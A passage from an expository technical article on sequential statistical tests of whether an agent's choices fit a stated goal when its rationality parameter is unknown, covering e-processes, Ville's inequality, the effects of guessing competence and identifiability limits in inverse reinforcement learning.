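# Sequential tests of an agent's goal when its rationality or competence is unknown

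## What does a test of a goal hypothesis test?

A test of a goal hypothesis is a statistical procedure for deciding whether an agent's choices are compatible with a stated goal. It belongs to a larger family of methods that infer preferences from behavior. Economists do this with purchases. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function an agent was pursuing, given a record of what it did in some environment. Most of these methods estimate the goal that fits the record best, or a range of plausible goals. In a test, the tester instead names one candidate goal in advance and rejects it if the record is too improbable under that goal. In a sequential test, the record grows one choice at a time, and the tester may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

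A goal alone does not make any record of behavior improbable. To predict behavior from a reward function, an observer also needs an assumption about how the agent's actions depend on its rewards, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call a behavioral model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest such model is that the agent always takes a best action. Under that model, a chess player who wants to win never blunders, so a single blunder would prove that he wanted something else. A usable model has to allow for mistakes, so it needs a competence parameter, a number for how reliably the agent serves its goal. A goal hypothesis is the claim that an agent directs its choices at a stated utility function (a function that gives each outcome a value), without specifying how competent the agent is.

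The usual way to put competence into the model is Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × value). Written out in full:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the values drop out and the agent picks at random. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point to uses of the model in psychology, economics and AI, and they also derive it. Suppose an agent settles for choices that are good enough, so that on average it comes within some margin of the best available reward. Among all the choice distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, which is to say that it builds in the least extra structure. A wider margin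 corresponds to a smaller β. (The naming is a little unfortunate. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, but it is the inverse of one: a hot agent is an erratic agent, and its β is low.)

In practice, people often just pick a value for β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common form of the model amounts to setting β to 1, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β as the standard approach. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a wrong value harms the inference, and that a value that is too high does more harm than one that is too low.

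There are other models of imperfection besides Boltzmann choice. In a tremble model, which *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) traces to Harless and Camerer (1994), the agent takes the best option with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random from all the options, so large mistakes are as likely as small ones. In a noisy-execution model, the agent aims at a target and misses by a random amount, like a darts player, and the observer sees only where the dart lands. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) combines noisy execution with Boltzmann choice of the target. Its agent has one parameter for how well it chooses and one or more for how widely its throws scatter, so competence need not be a single number. The value of a target is the average reward after the scatter, so the best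 place to aim can depend on how accurate the agent is.

### The three-box example

An agent repeatedly picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. Goal G values only A: box A is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Goal H values only B in the same way. The unit is a convention, because the formula contains only the product of β and value, and doubling every value while halving β changes nothing. Assume for now that β stays constant and that earlier picks have no influence on later ones. Under G the Boltzmann formula becomes

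P(A) = e^β / (e^β + 2), P(B) = P(C) = 1 / (e^β + 2)

and under H the boxes A and B trade places.

| β | Favored box | Each other box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 4.5% |

The choice of the Boltzmann model matters little in this example. Because only one box is worth anything, a Boltzmann agent with β = 2 behaves the same as a trembling agent that takes its favorite 68% of the time and otherwise picks a box at random. The two models differ only when a menu contains a second-best option, which a Boltzmann agent takes more often than the worst option, while a trembling agent takes both equally often.

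Suppose an observer records twenty picks: A 3 times, B 14 times and C 3 times. The probability of that record under G depends on β. At β = 0, any particular sequence of twenty picks has probability 1/3^20. At β = 1, a sequence with these counts is about 427 times less probable, since a moderately competent A-seeker would have picked A more than three times. Under H, raising β from 0 to 1 makes the sequence about 140 times more probable. When β is the same for both goals and above 0, H fits the record better than G. But the observer doesn't know whether the agent would be equally competent under both goals, and a clumsy A-seeker may be a better rival to a competent B-seeker than a skilled A-seeker is.

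### Hypotheses and likelihood ratios

In statistics, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, one of which may have produced the data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) defines the null hypothesis as the set that the test tries to reject, and the alternative hypothesis as the set that the tester compares it against. A simple hypothesis, such as "the agent pursues G with β = 1", contains a single distribution. "The agent pursues G" is composite because it contains a different distribution for every β from 0 upward. Here β is a nuisance parameter, meaning that the tester isn't trying to learn it but it changes the probability of every record.

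A false rejection is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The tester chooses the largest acceptable chance of a false rejection, called α (alpha), which is usually 5%.

The basic measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under an alternative distribution divided by their probability under a null distribution. Take H against G, and let the tester know, for the moment, that β = 1 under either goal. Each pick of B multiplies the ratio by 0.576/0.212, which is e, or about 2.72. Each pick of A divides it by the same number, and a pick of C leaves it where it was. After any number of picks the ratio is therefore

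e^(number of Bs − number of As)

so the tester need only count B's lead over A. How large a lead is enough to reject G depends on how often the tester looks.

### Why looking more than once is dangerous

An ordinary significance test limits false rejections when the tester looks at the data once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. People who watch data arrive seldom do this; they keep looking until the result is significant, then stop. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this produces a false finding in a trial of two equally good treatments, with a test at the 5% level on every look. The chance is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited looks, a false finding is certain. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated a school trial with a hundred looks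 and found a rate of 37.6%. Each look is another chance for random variation to make the result significant, and a tester who stops at that point doesn't collect the later data that could reverse it.

Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter significance level at each look, such as roughly 1% each time for ten planned looks. This works, but the tester must decide the number of looks in advance, and someone watching an agent choice by choice may not know it.

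A threshold designed for one look at the data can fail badly when a tester uses it for many, as a coin example in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) shows. The task is to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 and rejects fairness if the final likelihood ratio exceeds about 0.96. The ratio starts at 1 and rises with each head, so a tester who applied this threshold after every toss would reject a fair coin whenever the first toss came up heads.

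A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. "Stop after twenty picks" and "stop when B leads A by three" are stopping times, but "stop just before the agent's next mistake" is not. A sequential tester needs a threshold that limits false rejections under every stopping time, including unplanned ones.

### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville supplied such a threshold in 1939. It rests on a fact about averages. Suppose G is true with β = 1. Then the next pick multiplies the likelihood ratio, on average, by

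0.212 × e + 0.576 × 1/e + 0.212 × 1 = 0.576 + 0.212 + 0.212 = 1

and the same holds for any likelihood ratio whose denominator is the true distribution. (Weight each ratio q/p by its probability p, and what remains is q; the q's add up to 1.) So the ratio starts at 1 and, as long as the null hypothesis is true, has no tendency to rise. Ramdas and Wang compare it to the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. Clever timing does not help the gambler. Because wealth can never fall below zero, its expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, a result known as the optional stopping theorem.

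Suppose a tester stops the first time the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α. If r is the chance that this ever happens under the null hypothesis, the ratio's expected value at stopping is at least r/α. That expected value cannot exceed 1, so r is at most α, which is Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore check the ratio after every pick, however many picks the agent makes, and reject a simple null hypothesis the first time the ratio reaches 1/α. When α is 5%, the threshold is 20.

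In the three-box example with β = 1, the ratio reaches 20 when B leads A by three picks, since e^3 is 20.1. Under G, the agent seeks A and is e times as likely to pick A as B, so the chance that B's lead ever grows by one more pick is 1/e. The chance that B ever leads by three picks is therefore 1/e^3, or 4.98%, which is almost exactly the 5% bound, even if the tester watches forever.

It is not always so close. If the tester knows that β = 2, a lead of one gives a ratio of 7.4 and a lead of two gives 54.6, which is so far past 20 that the true rate of false rejection is only 1.8%. Ramdas and colleagues say that people often treat this overshoot as secondary. That is fair when each observation carries little information, but in the three-box example a single pick by a competent agent carries a lot.

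Because a sequential test can stop early, it can need fewer observations on average despite its higher threshold. For a real B-seeker with β = 1, B gains on A by an average of 0.36 picks per round, so a lead of three takes a little over eight picks. This average gain in the logarithm of the evidence is the growth rate. Ramdas and Wang show that for a simple null and a simple alternative, no valid measure of evidence has a higher long-run growth rate than the likelihood ratio. In their coin example, a sequential test with thresholds at 20 and 0.05 stops after an average of about 138 tosses if the coin is fair and 139 if it lands heads 60% of the time, while the fixed test takes 280.

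These figures assume that the tester knows the alternative exactly and is willing to stop for either answer. Otherwise, protection against unlimited looking usually reduces power, the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis. In the school trial that *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated, three tests based on Ville's inequality produced false positives about 2% of the time. This was below the permitted 5% in part because the testers looked only after every tenth pupil and the simulation ended at 1,000 pupils per group, whereas the inequality covers looking after every pupil indefinitely.

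### When competence is unknown

Everything so far assumes a simple null hypothesis, with β known. The goal hypothesis G covers A-seekers with any β, and a ratio that is a fair bet against one with β = 1 need not be a fair bet against a clumsier one. The tool for composite null hypotheses like G is the e-process, a nonnegative running measure of evidence. Its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time under every distribution in the null hypothesis, which for G means under every β.

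Ramdas and colleagues give an equivalent description in terms of gamblers, one for each value of β. They all watch the same picks, but each bets at the odds that would be fair for an A-seeker with that gambler's β. An e-process for G never exceeds the wealth of the poorest gambler. So strong evidence against a skilled A-seeker can't make the e-process large unless there is also strong evidence against a mediocre one and a hopeless one.

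Ville's inequality carries over. If the tester rejects G when an e-process reaches 1/α, then

P(the test ever rejects G, when G is true with parameter β) ≤ α, for every β ≥ 0

This property is called uniform error control. A test does not have it if its 5% rate of wrongful rejection holds only on average over a range of β, or only at the β that seems most likely. A tester who requires uniform error control doesn't need to know, or even have an opinion about, how good the agent is at pursuing its goal.

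Ramdas and Wang also prove a converse: any sequential test with uniform error control is equivalent to comparing some e-process with 1/α. Considering only e-processes therefore excludes no valid test. But a valid e-process can be useless, as the constant 1 is an e-process for every null hypothesis and never rejects any of them. The difficulty is in building an e-process that is valid at every β and still grows quickly when the hypothesized goal is wrong. Universal inference, which divides by the likelihood under the best-fitting null distribution, is one general method for doing so.

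Developers have begun to use e-processes on AI agents. *E-valuator* (2025) follows an agent's run step by step and raises an alarm when the run appears to be failing, while limiting false alarms. Its hypotheses are about whether the run succeeds, not what the agent is trying to do.

### What a rejection means, and what its absence means

When a tester compares two goals, G and H, neither is a natural default, so each serves as the null hypothesis in its own test. The tester runs one e-process against G and another against H on the same picks, and may reject one goal, both, or neither.

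Rejecting both G and H is sensible if the agent actually wants C, but whether the tests can do so depends on the alternatives they include. With β = 1, the ratio of H to G stays the same however often the agent picks C. If the tester instead compares each of them with a goal that values only C, three Cs in a row are enough to reject both. Rejecting G therefore does not establish H; it shows only that something other than G accounts for the picks far better.

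An agent with β = 0 fits G and H equally, so both null hypotheses are true of it. Two tests at the 5% level could then falsely reject at least one of them up to 10% of the time. For any more competent agent, at most one of the two goals is true, and the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%.

The test rejects the combined claim that the agent pursues G and chooses by the Boltzmann formula at some constant β. An agent that wants A but has mixed up the labels on A and B will pick B most of the time, and a valid test will reject G, because no value of β describes that kind of mistake. In richer settings, Skalse and Abate show that standard behavioral models tolerate some kinds of error, but that even a slightly wrong assumption about how the agent discounts the future, or about how its environment responds to its actions, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Uniform error control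 limits false rejections of a goal when β is unknown, but only if the model of choice is correct.

Failing to reject a goal does not confirm it. Abraham Wald's original sequential tests, from the 1940s, had a second boundary at which the tester accepted the null hypothesis and stopped. The tests described here have no such boundary, so they either reject the goal or continue. A goal may remain unrejected because the agent has it, because the agent is choosing at random, because the tester compared the goal with the wrong rivals, or because the tester has seen too few choices. For example, if the first two picks are both B, the ratio of H to G at β = 1 is 7.4. That is well below the 20 needed to reject G, so G is not rejected even though both picks favor H.

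## What goes wrong when the agent's competence is guessed?

The simplest way to handle an unknown β is to guess a value and treat it as known. If the guess is wrong, the threshold of 20 no longer limits false rejections to 5%, because a likelihood ratio is a fair bet against a goal only if its denominator is the agent's true distribution.

The agent in the three-box example might be a clumsy A-seeker with β = 0.3. Suppose the tester assumes that any A-seeker would have β = 3 and compares that hypothesis with a B-seeker with β = 0.5.

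| Pick | True probability | Assumed under G (β = 3) | Under H (β = 0.5) | Ratio of H to G | Logarithm of the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40.3% | 90.9% | 27.4% | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| B | 29.9% | 4.5% | 45.2% | 9.98 | +2.30 |
| C | 29.9% | 4.5% | 27.4% | 6.05 | +1.80 |

The average change in the logarithm is 0.403 × (−1.20) + 0.299 × 2.30 + 0.299 × 1.80, or about +0.74 per pick in favor of H. The test rejects G when the ratio reaches 20, which has a logarithm of 3.0, so dividing 3.0 by 0.74 would suggest that rejection takes about four picks on average. The true average is closer to five and a half, because the ratio moves in large jumps and usually lands well past 20. Although the agent wants A and picks A more often than any other box, the test rejects this true goal within two picks 36% of the time and within ten picks 89% of the time, and is certain to reject it eventually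 if the tester keeps watching.

The row for C shows where the error comes from. Neither goal values C, yet each pick of C multiplies the evidence for H by six, because the tester allowed for clumsiness under H but not under G. A pick of C shows only that the agent is clumsier than the tester assumed. If the tester had used β = 0.3 for G, the logarithm would have fallen by about 0.06 per pick.

Using the same guess for both goals removes this particular unfairness but doesn't restore the guarantee. If the tester assumes a value β′ for both, the ratio is e^(β′ × B's lead over A), so the lead needed for rejection is 3.0/β′, rounded up. The chance that B ever gets that far ahead depends on the true β, and for a lead of k picks it is e^(−βk). For an A-seeker with a true β of 1, the results are:

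| Assumed β′ | Lead needed to reject G | Chance of rejecting G, though true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 36.8% |

Apart from rounding, the false-rejection rate is 0.05^(β/β′), so it depends only on the ratio of the true value β to the assumed value β′. For the clumsy agent with β = 0.3, a tester who assumes 3 for both goals wrongly rejects G 74% of the time.

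### Why overestimates do more harm

A high β makes mistakes nearly impossible. An A-seeker with β = 10 picks B about once in 22,000 picks. If the tester assumes β = 10 and the agent slips once, that pick counts heavily against the true goal, and the penalty grows without limit as the assumed β rises. Guessing too low has a bounded penalty, because even at β = 0 an A-seeker picks A a third of the time, so no correct pick can reduce the true goal's likelihood by more than a factor of three.

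In the three-box example, an underestimate never breaks the 5% guarantee, because an A-seeker who is better than assumed picks A more often, and those picks lower the ratio. But an underestimate slows the test. Suppose the agent is a B-seeker with β = 0.5. If the tester assumes β = 0.3 under G, the log evidence against G grows by about 0.06 per pick, and rejection takes around 50 picks. If the tester assumes β = 3, it grows by 1.2 per pick, but most of that growth would also appear if the agent were a clumsy A-seeker.

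A low guess is not always safe. If the goal instead makes box A worth 1, B worth 0.9 and C worth nothing, an agent with β = 3 picks B 41% of the time, because B is nearly as good as A. A tester who assumes β = 0 expects 33%, so the extra Bs look like evidence that the agent wants B. Against H with β = 0.5, the log ratio rises by about 0.011 per pick, so this test also rejects the true goal, but only after about 270 picks.

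*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* measured the asymmetry for methods that estimate a goal. The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, and the unknown reward gave each color a value. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback of one type. In a demonstration, the person walks through the grid. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes. In an e-stop (emergency stop), the person sees a robot's planned route and chooses where to halt the robot. The experimenters then inferred the reward with β set to 1, with the true β, and with a β fitted beforehand to feedback on four known rewards.

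They scored each result by regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behavior as good as the true reward would produce, and 1 if it leads to behavior no better than random. When the simulated person was very noisy, so that β = 1 was an overestimate, the default value did significantly worse than the fitted one, which came close to the true one. When β = 1 was an underestimate, the default did about as well as the fitted and true values.

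The reason follows from the paper's proofs. If a person always chooses optimally, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. After a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. A high β also concentrates the observer's belief on few rewards, so the observer is more confident as well as more likely to be wrong.

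A fitted β also helped with some simulated people who don't follow the Boltzmann formula. For those who were both shortsighted and gave too much weight to intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted one and 0.05 with an exact model of the two biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart. For simulated people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, fitting β made little difference. In a study with seven real users, the fitted β improved inference from demonstrations, which users had to give through slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which the users found easy and answered almost optimally.

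Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern with a different method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their system with every combination of true and assumed β, drawn from four values that ranged from random to optimal behavior, using 30 random seeds. With very few demonstrations, the system did best when the assumed β was below the true one. With more demonstrations, using the correct value mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate.

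These experiments measure the average quality of the inferred reward, not how often a test would reject the true goal. A method can have low average regret and still fail badly for the least competent agents.

### More confidence from worse behavior

A fixed competence parameter can also make an observer more confident as the agent's behavior becomes more erratic. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, proved this for a widely used formula by Ramirez and Geffner. Goal recognition is the task of working out which of several known goals an agent is heading for, usually while it is still on its way. The formula gives each goal the score

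1 / (1 + e^(β × cost difference))

where the cost difference is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps, minus the cost of the cheapest plan that does not include them all. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1.

In one example, an agent on a grid walks straight toward the first of three goals, then partway there starts walking in circles that return to the same cell. This should make an observer less sure that the agent is heading for the first goal, or for any goal. But with β = 0.1, the probability of the first goal rises from 42% on the first visit to the cell to 47% on the second and 48% on the tenth.

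The 1 in the denominator causes this. It keeps the goals' scores close together while the cost differences are small, but each wasted loop adds the same amount to every goal's cost difference, and the 1 soon becomes negligible. The extra cost then multiplies every score by the same factor, which rescaling cancels, leaving the first goal's original advantage at full strength. Another problem with β = 1 is that, on a zigzag path, the formula gives one goal a probability of 98% and, about half a dozen steps later, gives another 99.5%.

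As a remedy, Masters and Sardina let the path itself determine β. Their rationality measure is

the largest value, over all goals, of (cost of the best plan) / (cost of the best plan that includes the observed steps)

The measure equals 1 if the agent is on an optimal path to at least one goal and falls as the agent wastes effort with respect to all of them. They set β to this measure raised to a chosen power and drop the 1 from the denominator. With a power of 2, the probability of the first goal in the looping example falls from 98% on the first visit to 58% on the second and 34% on the tenth, close to the 33% of a blind guess.

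This makes confidence respond sensibly to erratic behavior, but it doesn't change the ranking of the goals, so a wrong goal that was ahead before the correction stays ahead. The designer also chooses the power that controls how fast confidence drops, and the method doesn't guarantee that a reported confidence of 98% corresponds to a 2% error rate.

### Estimating competence along the way

The obvious repair is to learn β from the agent's choices. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, worked out how to do this when the observer knows the values of the options. The observer starts with a prior distribution over β, which states how plausible each value is before any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice. After n choices with a total value of u, the prior has been multiplied by

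e^(βu) / (sum of e^(β × value) over all options)^n

so the observer need only keep two numbers, the count of choices and their total value.

In their example, the agent chooses among options worth 0, 2 and 10, and the observer starts with a nearly flat prior on β with a mean of 10. The mean rises to 10.2 if the agent picks the best option three times, and only to 10.5 if it does so thirty times. If the agent instead picks each option once, the mean drops to 0.11. Perfect choices hardly distinguish a very good agent from an even better one, but a couple of bad mistakes rule out high competence. An observer who starts with an optimistic prior may therefore overestimate the agent's competence until its first mistake.

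The update assumes that the values are known, but a tester who doubts the goal doesn't know them. The twenty picks from the previous section (A 3 times, B 14 times, C 3 times) fit best with β = 1.54 if the agent wants B, and with β = 0 if it wants A. The tester therefore needs a separate estimate of competence for each candidate goal. In another version of their paper, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz give a joint update for an observer who doesn't know the agent's payoffs, beliefs or error rate, but they concede that it is hard to compute in realistic cases.

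Some applications can avoid separating competence from values. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), a planner learns people's costs from their stated preferences. Each person has an unknown β, and the planner estimates only the product of β and that person's cost parameters. A goal test can also use this product, but it must allow for every size the product could have under the null hypothesis.

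Other recent work lets β vary between judgments. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates how likely it is that a human rater's choice between two answers reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on a first impression. The training procedure then gives that choice a β between 0 and 1, which is lower when bias is more likely. This reduced the bias in the trained model, even when three quarters of the training labels were biased. It would be a poor way to test a goal, though, because β depends on which answer the rater chose, so a tester could dismiss choices that count against the hypothesis as incompetence. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study agents that pursue their goal poorly at first and then improve, so no single β describes them. They prove guarantees for some inference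 methods and show that none are possible for others.

### One estimate for each candidate behavior

Albrecht and Stone (2017) came closest to the tester's problem in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, because they inferred the kind of agent and its parameters together. The observer has a list of possible behaviors, called types, and keeps a separate parameter estimate for each. After every action, the observer revises the estimates for some or all types, then multiplies the belief in each type by the probability that the type, with its current estimate, would have taken that action.

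The experiment used a game in which agents move around a grid and collect items, some of which are too heavy for one agent. Two of the four agent types choose their own targets, and the other two follow other agents. Each type had three unknown parameters: its skill level, how far it could see, and how wide its field of view was. The observer controlled one agent and had to work out its partner's type. The results below are averages over 500 games on a 10-by-10 grid.

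| Parameters that the observer used | Final belief in the true type |
| --- | --- |
| Correct values for the true type | 0.975 |
| Fixed random values | 0.314 |
| Estimates by gradient ascent | 0.313 |
| Estimates by approximate Bayesian updating | 0.401 |
| Estimates by global optimization, 10 trial points | 0.482 |
| Estimates by global optimization, 50 trial points | 0.574 |

A blind guess among four types would give 0.25. Estimation helped except in the gradient method, but even the best version did much worse than the observer with correct parameters. In every version, the observer ended the average game with more than 90% of its belief on a single type, so with estimated parameters it was often confident and wrong. This hurt the team's performance. The team collected all items in 98% of games with correct parameters and in 71% with random ones.

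Part of the problem is that the observer doesn't re-evaluate earlier actions when its parameter estimates change. If an early estimate for the true type was bad, the early actions looked improbable, and the observer's belief in that type still carries the penalty after the estimate improves. A single action can even eliminate the true type permanently. If an agent acts at random half the time but the observer estimates that it never does, the first random action has probability zero under the true type, and no later evidence can restore that type. Albrecht and Stone avoid this by giving every action a small probability under every type, which makes the penalty finite, though it can still be large. They also say they have no formal theory of how parameter estimates affect the belief in types.

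### Why a good estimate gives no bound

Better estimation would improve these figures, but it cannot by itself provide uniform error control, even under favorable conditions. Suppose the tester watches the agent make twenty picks in pursuit of a known goal in the three-box example, fits β to them, and then tests G on fresh picks, using the fitted value for both goals. Suppose too that the agent's β is the same in both phases. The chance of rejecting G when it is true, averaged over all possible outcomes of the first twenty picks, is then as follows.

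| True β | Chance of rejecting G, though true |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| just above 0 | 52% |

At β = 1, the procedure's false-rejection rate looks fine only when averaged over calibrations. Nearly one calibration in five produces an estimate of β above 1.5, and after such a calibration the false-rejection rate is at least 13.5%. The other calibrations make the test cautious enough to offset this in the average.

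For clumsier agents even the average exceeds 5%. The typical error of the estimate is about 0.45 across this range of β, which is tolerable when β is 1 but larger than β itself when β is 0.3. The false-rejection rate depends on the ratio of the true β to the assumed one, so the same absolute error matters more for a clumsier agent. When β is barely above 0, the estimate is positive about half the time by chance. The tester then assumes the agent is somewhat competent, while B's lead over A wanders almost without direction and nearly always reaches the threshold eventually.

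More calibration picks would lower the false-rejection rate at any given β above 0. But for any number of picks, some β is too small to distinguish from zero using the estimate, and the false-rejection rate for an agent with that β is still close to a half. A tester who knew that β was above some minimum could collect enough picks to prevent this, but that minimum is itself an assumption about competence.

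Calibration also relies on the agent being as competent at the known goal as at the one being tested. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that this held for simulated shortsighted people, whose fitted β was about the same for every reward. For simulated people who were overly optimistic, β varied between rewards, so a value fitted on one goal could be wrong for the next. The paper's calibration also required telling people which reward to pursue and trusting them to pursue it. A tester who doubts what an agent wants may have no comparable way to give it a known goal.

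## When can behavior separate two goals if competence is unknown?

Some pairs of goals predict exactly the same choices once competence is free to vary, so no record of choices, however long, can distinguish them. Other pairs predict different choices, but the smaller the difference, the larger the minimum number of choices a test needs. These limits come from the hypotheses themselves, so a better statistical method cannot remove them.

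### Goals that no record can separate

β and the values enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product, and a goal hypothesis allows every β. "A is worth 1" and "A is worth 10" therefore contain the same distributions, so they are one hypothesis. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

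Adding the same amount to every value also changes nothing, because the amount cancels out of the formula. So "A 1, B 0.9, C 0" and "A 30, B 28, C 10" are the same goal. With three boxes and an unknown β, choices can reveal only how a goal ranks the boxes and where the middle one's value lies between the best and the worst.

A tester loses little by not knowing the scale of the payoffs. Virk and colleagues show that an observer who assumes the wrong scale misestimates the players' rationality by the same factor, but still gets the relative importance of the payoffs right. In their simulations, this held even when the assumed scale was ten times too large or too small.

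Skalse and Abate prove something similar for single agents. If an observer with unlimited data infers a reward using the wrong β, the result is equivalent to the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, so it ranks all courses of action correctly. No other kind of error in the Boltzmann model is harmless in this sense. Guessing β did so much damage in the three-box tests because they fixed the values at 1 and 0, so a wrong β could not become a harmless change of scale. Treating β as unknown removes that problem.

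Every goal hypothesis includes the random agent, with β = 0. When β is slightly above 0, agents with different goals behave only slightly differently, and this small difference determines most of the sample sizes below.

Negative values of β would cause a further overlap. An agent with β = −1 under goal G picks A less often than the other boxes, so it behaves like an agent that wants to avoid A. Reversing the sign of both β and the values leaves every probability unchanged. If a tester offers only boxes A and B and allows negative β, G and H become the same hypothesis. At least one measure of goal-directedness does allow negative β, but a test of what an agent wants has to exclude it, because otherwise the hypothesis that an agent wants A would also include agents that avoid A.

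### When actions have consequences

More goals produce the same behavior when actions change the agent's situation. With three available actions, the agent has two free choice probabilities in each situation, but a reward function can assign three separate values, so one unknown always remains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the rewards that remain indistinguishable. One can add a bonus to the true reward for entering any situation, as long as one subtracts the same bonus, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. This change, called potential shaping, does not affect which actions look better.

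Skalse and Abate show that even when β is known, Boltzmann behavior leaves one ambiguity besides potential shaping. Suppose box A contains a red ticket half the time and a blue ticket half the time. One agent values red at 101 and blue at −99, and another values red at −99 and blue at 101. The box is worth 1 on average to both, so they make the same choices. If the chance of red rises to 51%, the box is worth 3 to the first agent and −1 to the second, so the second starts to avoid it.

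Two goals that no record of behavior can separate in one environment may call for very different behavior in another. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in how the environment responds to actions, however small, and that the two rewards can then be as far apart as their measure of distance allows. A tester may therefore be able to expose the difference by changing the environment. Skalse and Abate credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity.

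Some agents' goals are even harder to identify from behavior. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent that divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. Before buying, the agent values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents like this, behavior generally does not determine the reward well enough to identify the best course of action, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the discounting.

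### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

These results all assume a known model of choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who must infer the model as well. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases.

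Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function is compatible with every behavior. An agent that always picks B may want B, or it may want A and have a planner that outputs "pick B" whatever the reward is. More data cannot help, because this holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Observing the agent in other environments need not help either, since the planner can be wrong there too.

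The natural reply is that such explanations are contrived and that the observer should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply lists its actions.
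- The agent is perfectly rational, and it wants to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, and it wants to avoid exactly what it does.

The explanation that a person would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments and label it a conjecture. Another of their results does not need it. Whatever the true planner and reward are, reversing both gives an explanation of the same behavior that is about equally simple. So simplicity cannot even tell an agent's goal from its opposite. (Both results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which is hard to object to.)

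They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behavior or a plausible reward, and that observation cannot supply them. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

This argument also applies to tests of a goal hypothesis, but their assumptions are explicit. The Boltzmann formula with β ≥ 0 is a normative assumption that excludes the anti-rational planner and allows a planner that ignores its reward only if the agent acts at random. The tester also names the candidate goals in advance, which rules out "it wants to do exactly what it does."

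### The smallest divergence

Once the tester has fixed the model, it is possible to calculate how hard two goals are to separate. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent's true behavior is Q and a rival explanation is P, it is

D(Q, P) = sum over options of Q(option) × log(Q(option) / P(option))

This is the average amount one pick adds to the log-likelihood ratio of Q to P when Q is true. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

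A goal hypothesis contains one rival for each β, so the separation between the agent's behavior and goal G is the smallest of these divergences:

separation = minimum over β ≥ 0 of D(Q, G with parameter β)

The smallest one matters because an e-process can never exceed the wealth of the poorest gambler. Consider the gambler whose β comes closest to the agent's actual behavior. Even a gambler who knew Q exactly could not increase the logarithm of this wealth by more than D(Q, P) per pick on average. To reject G, the e-process must reach 1/α, whose logarithm is log(1/α). Hence

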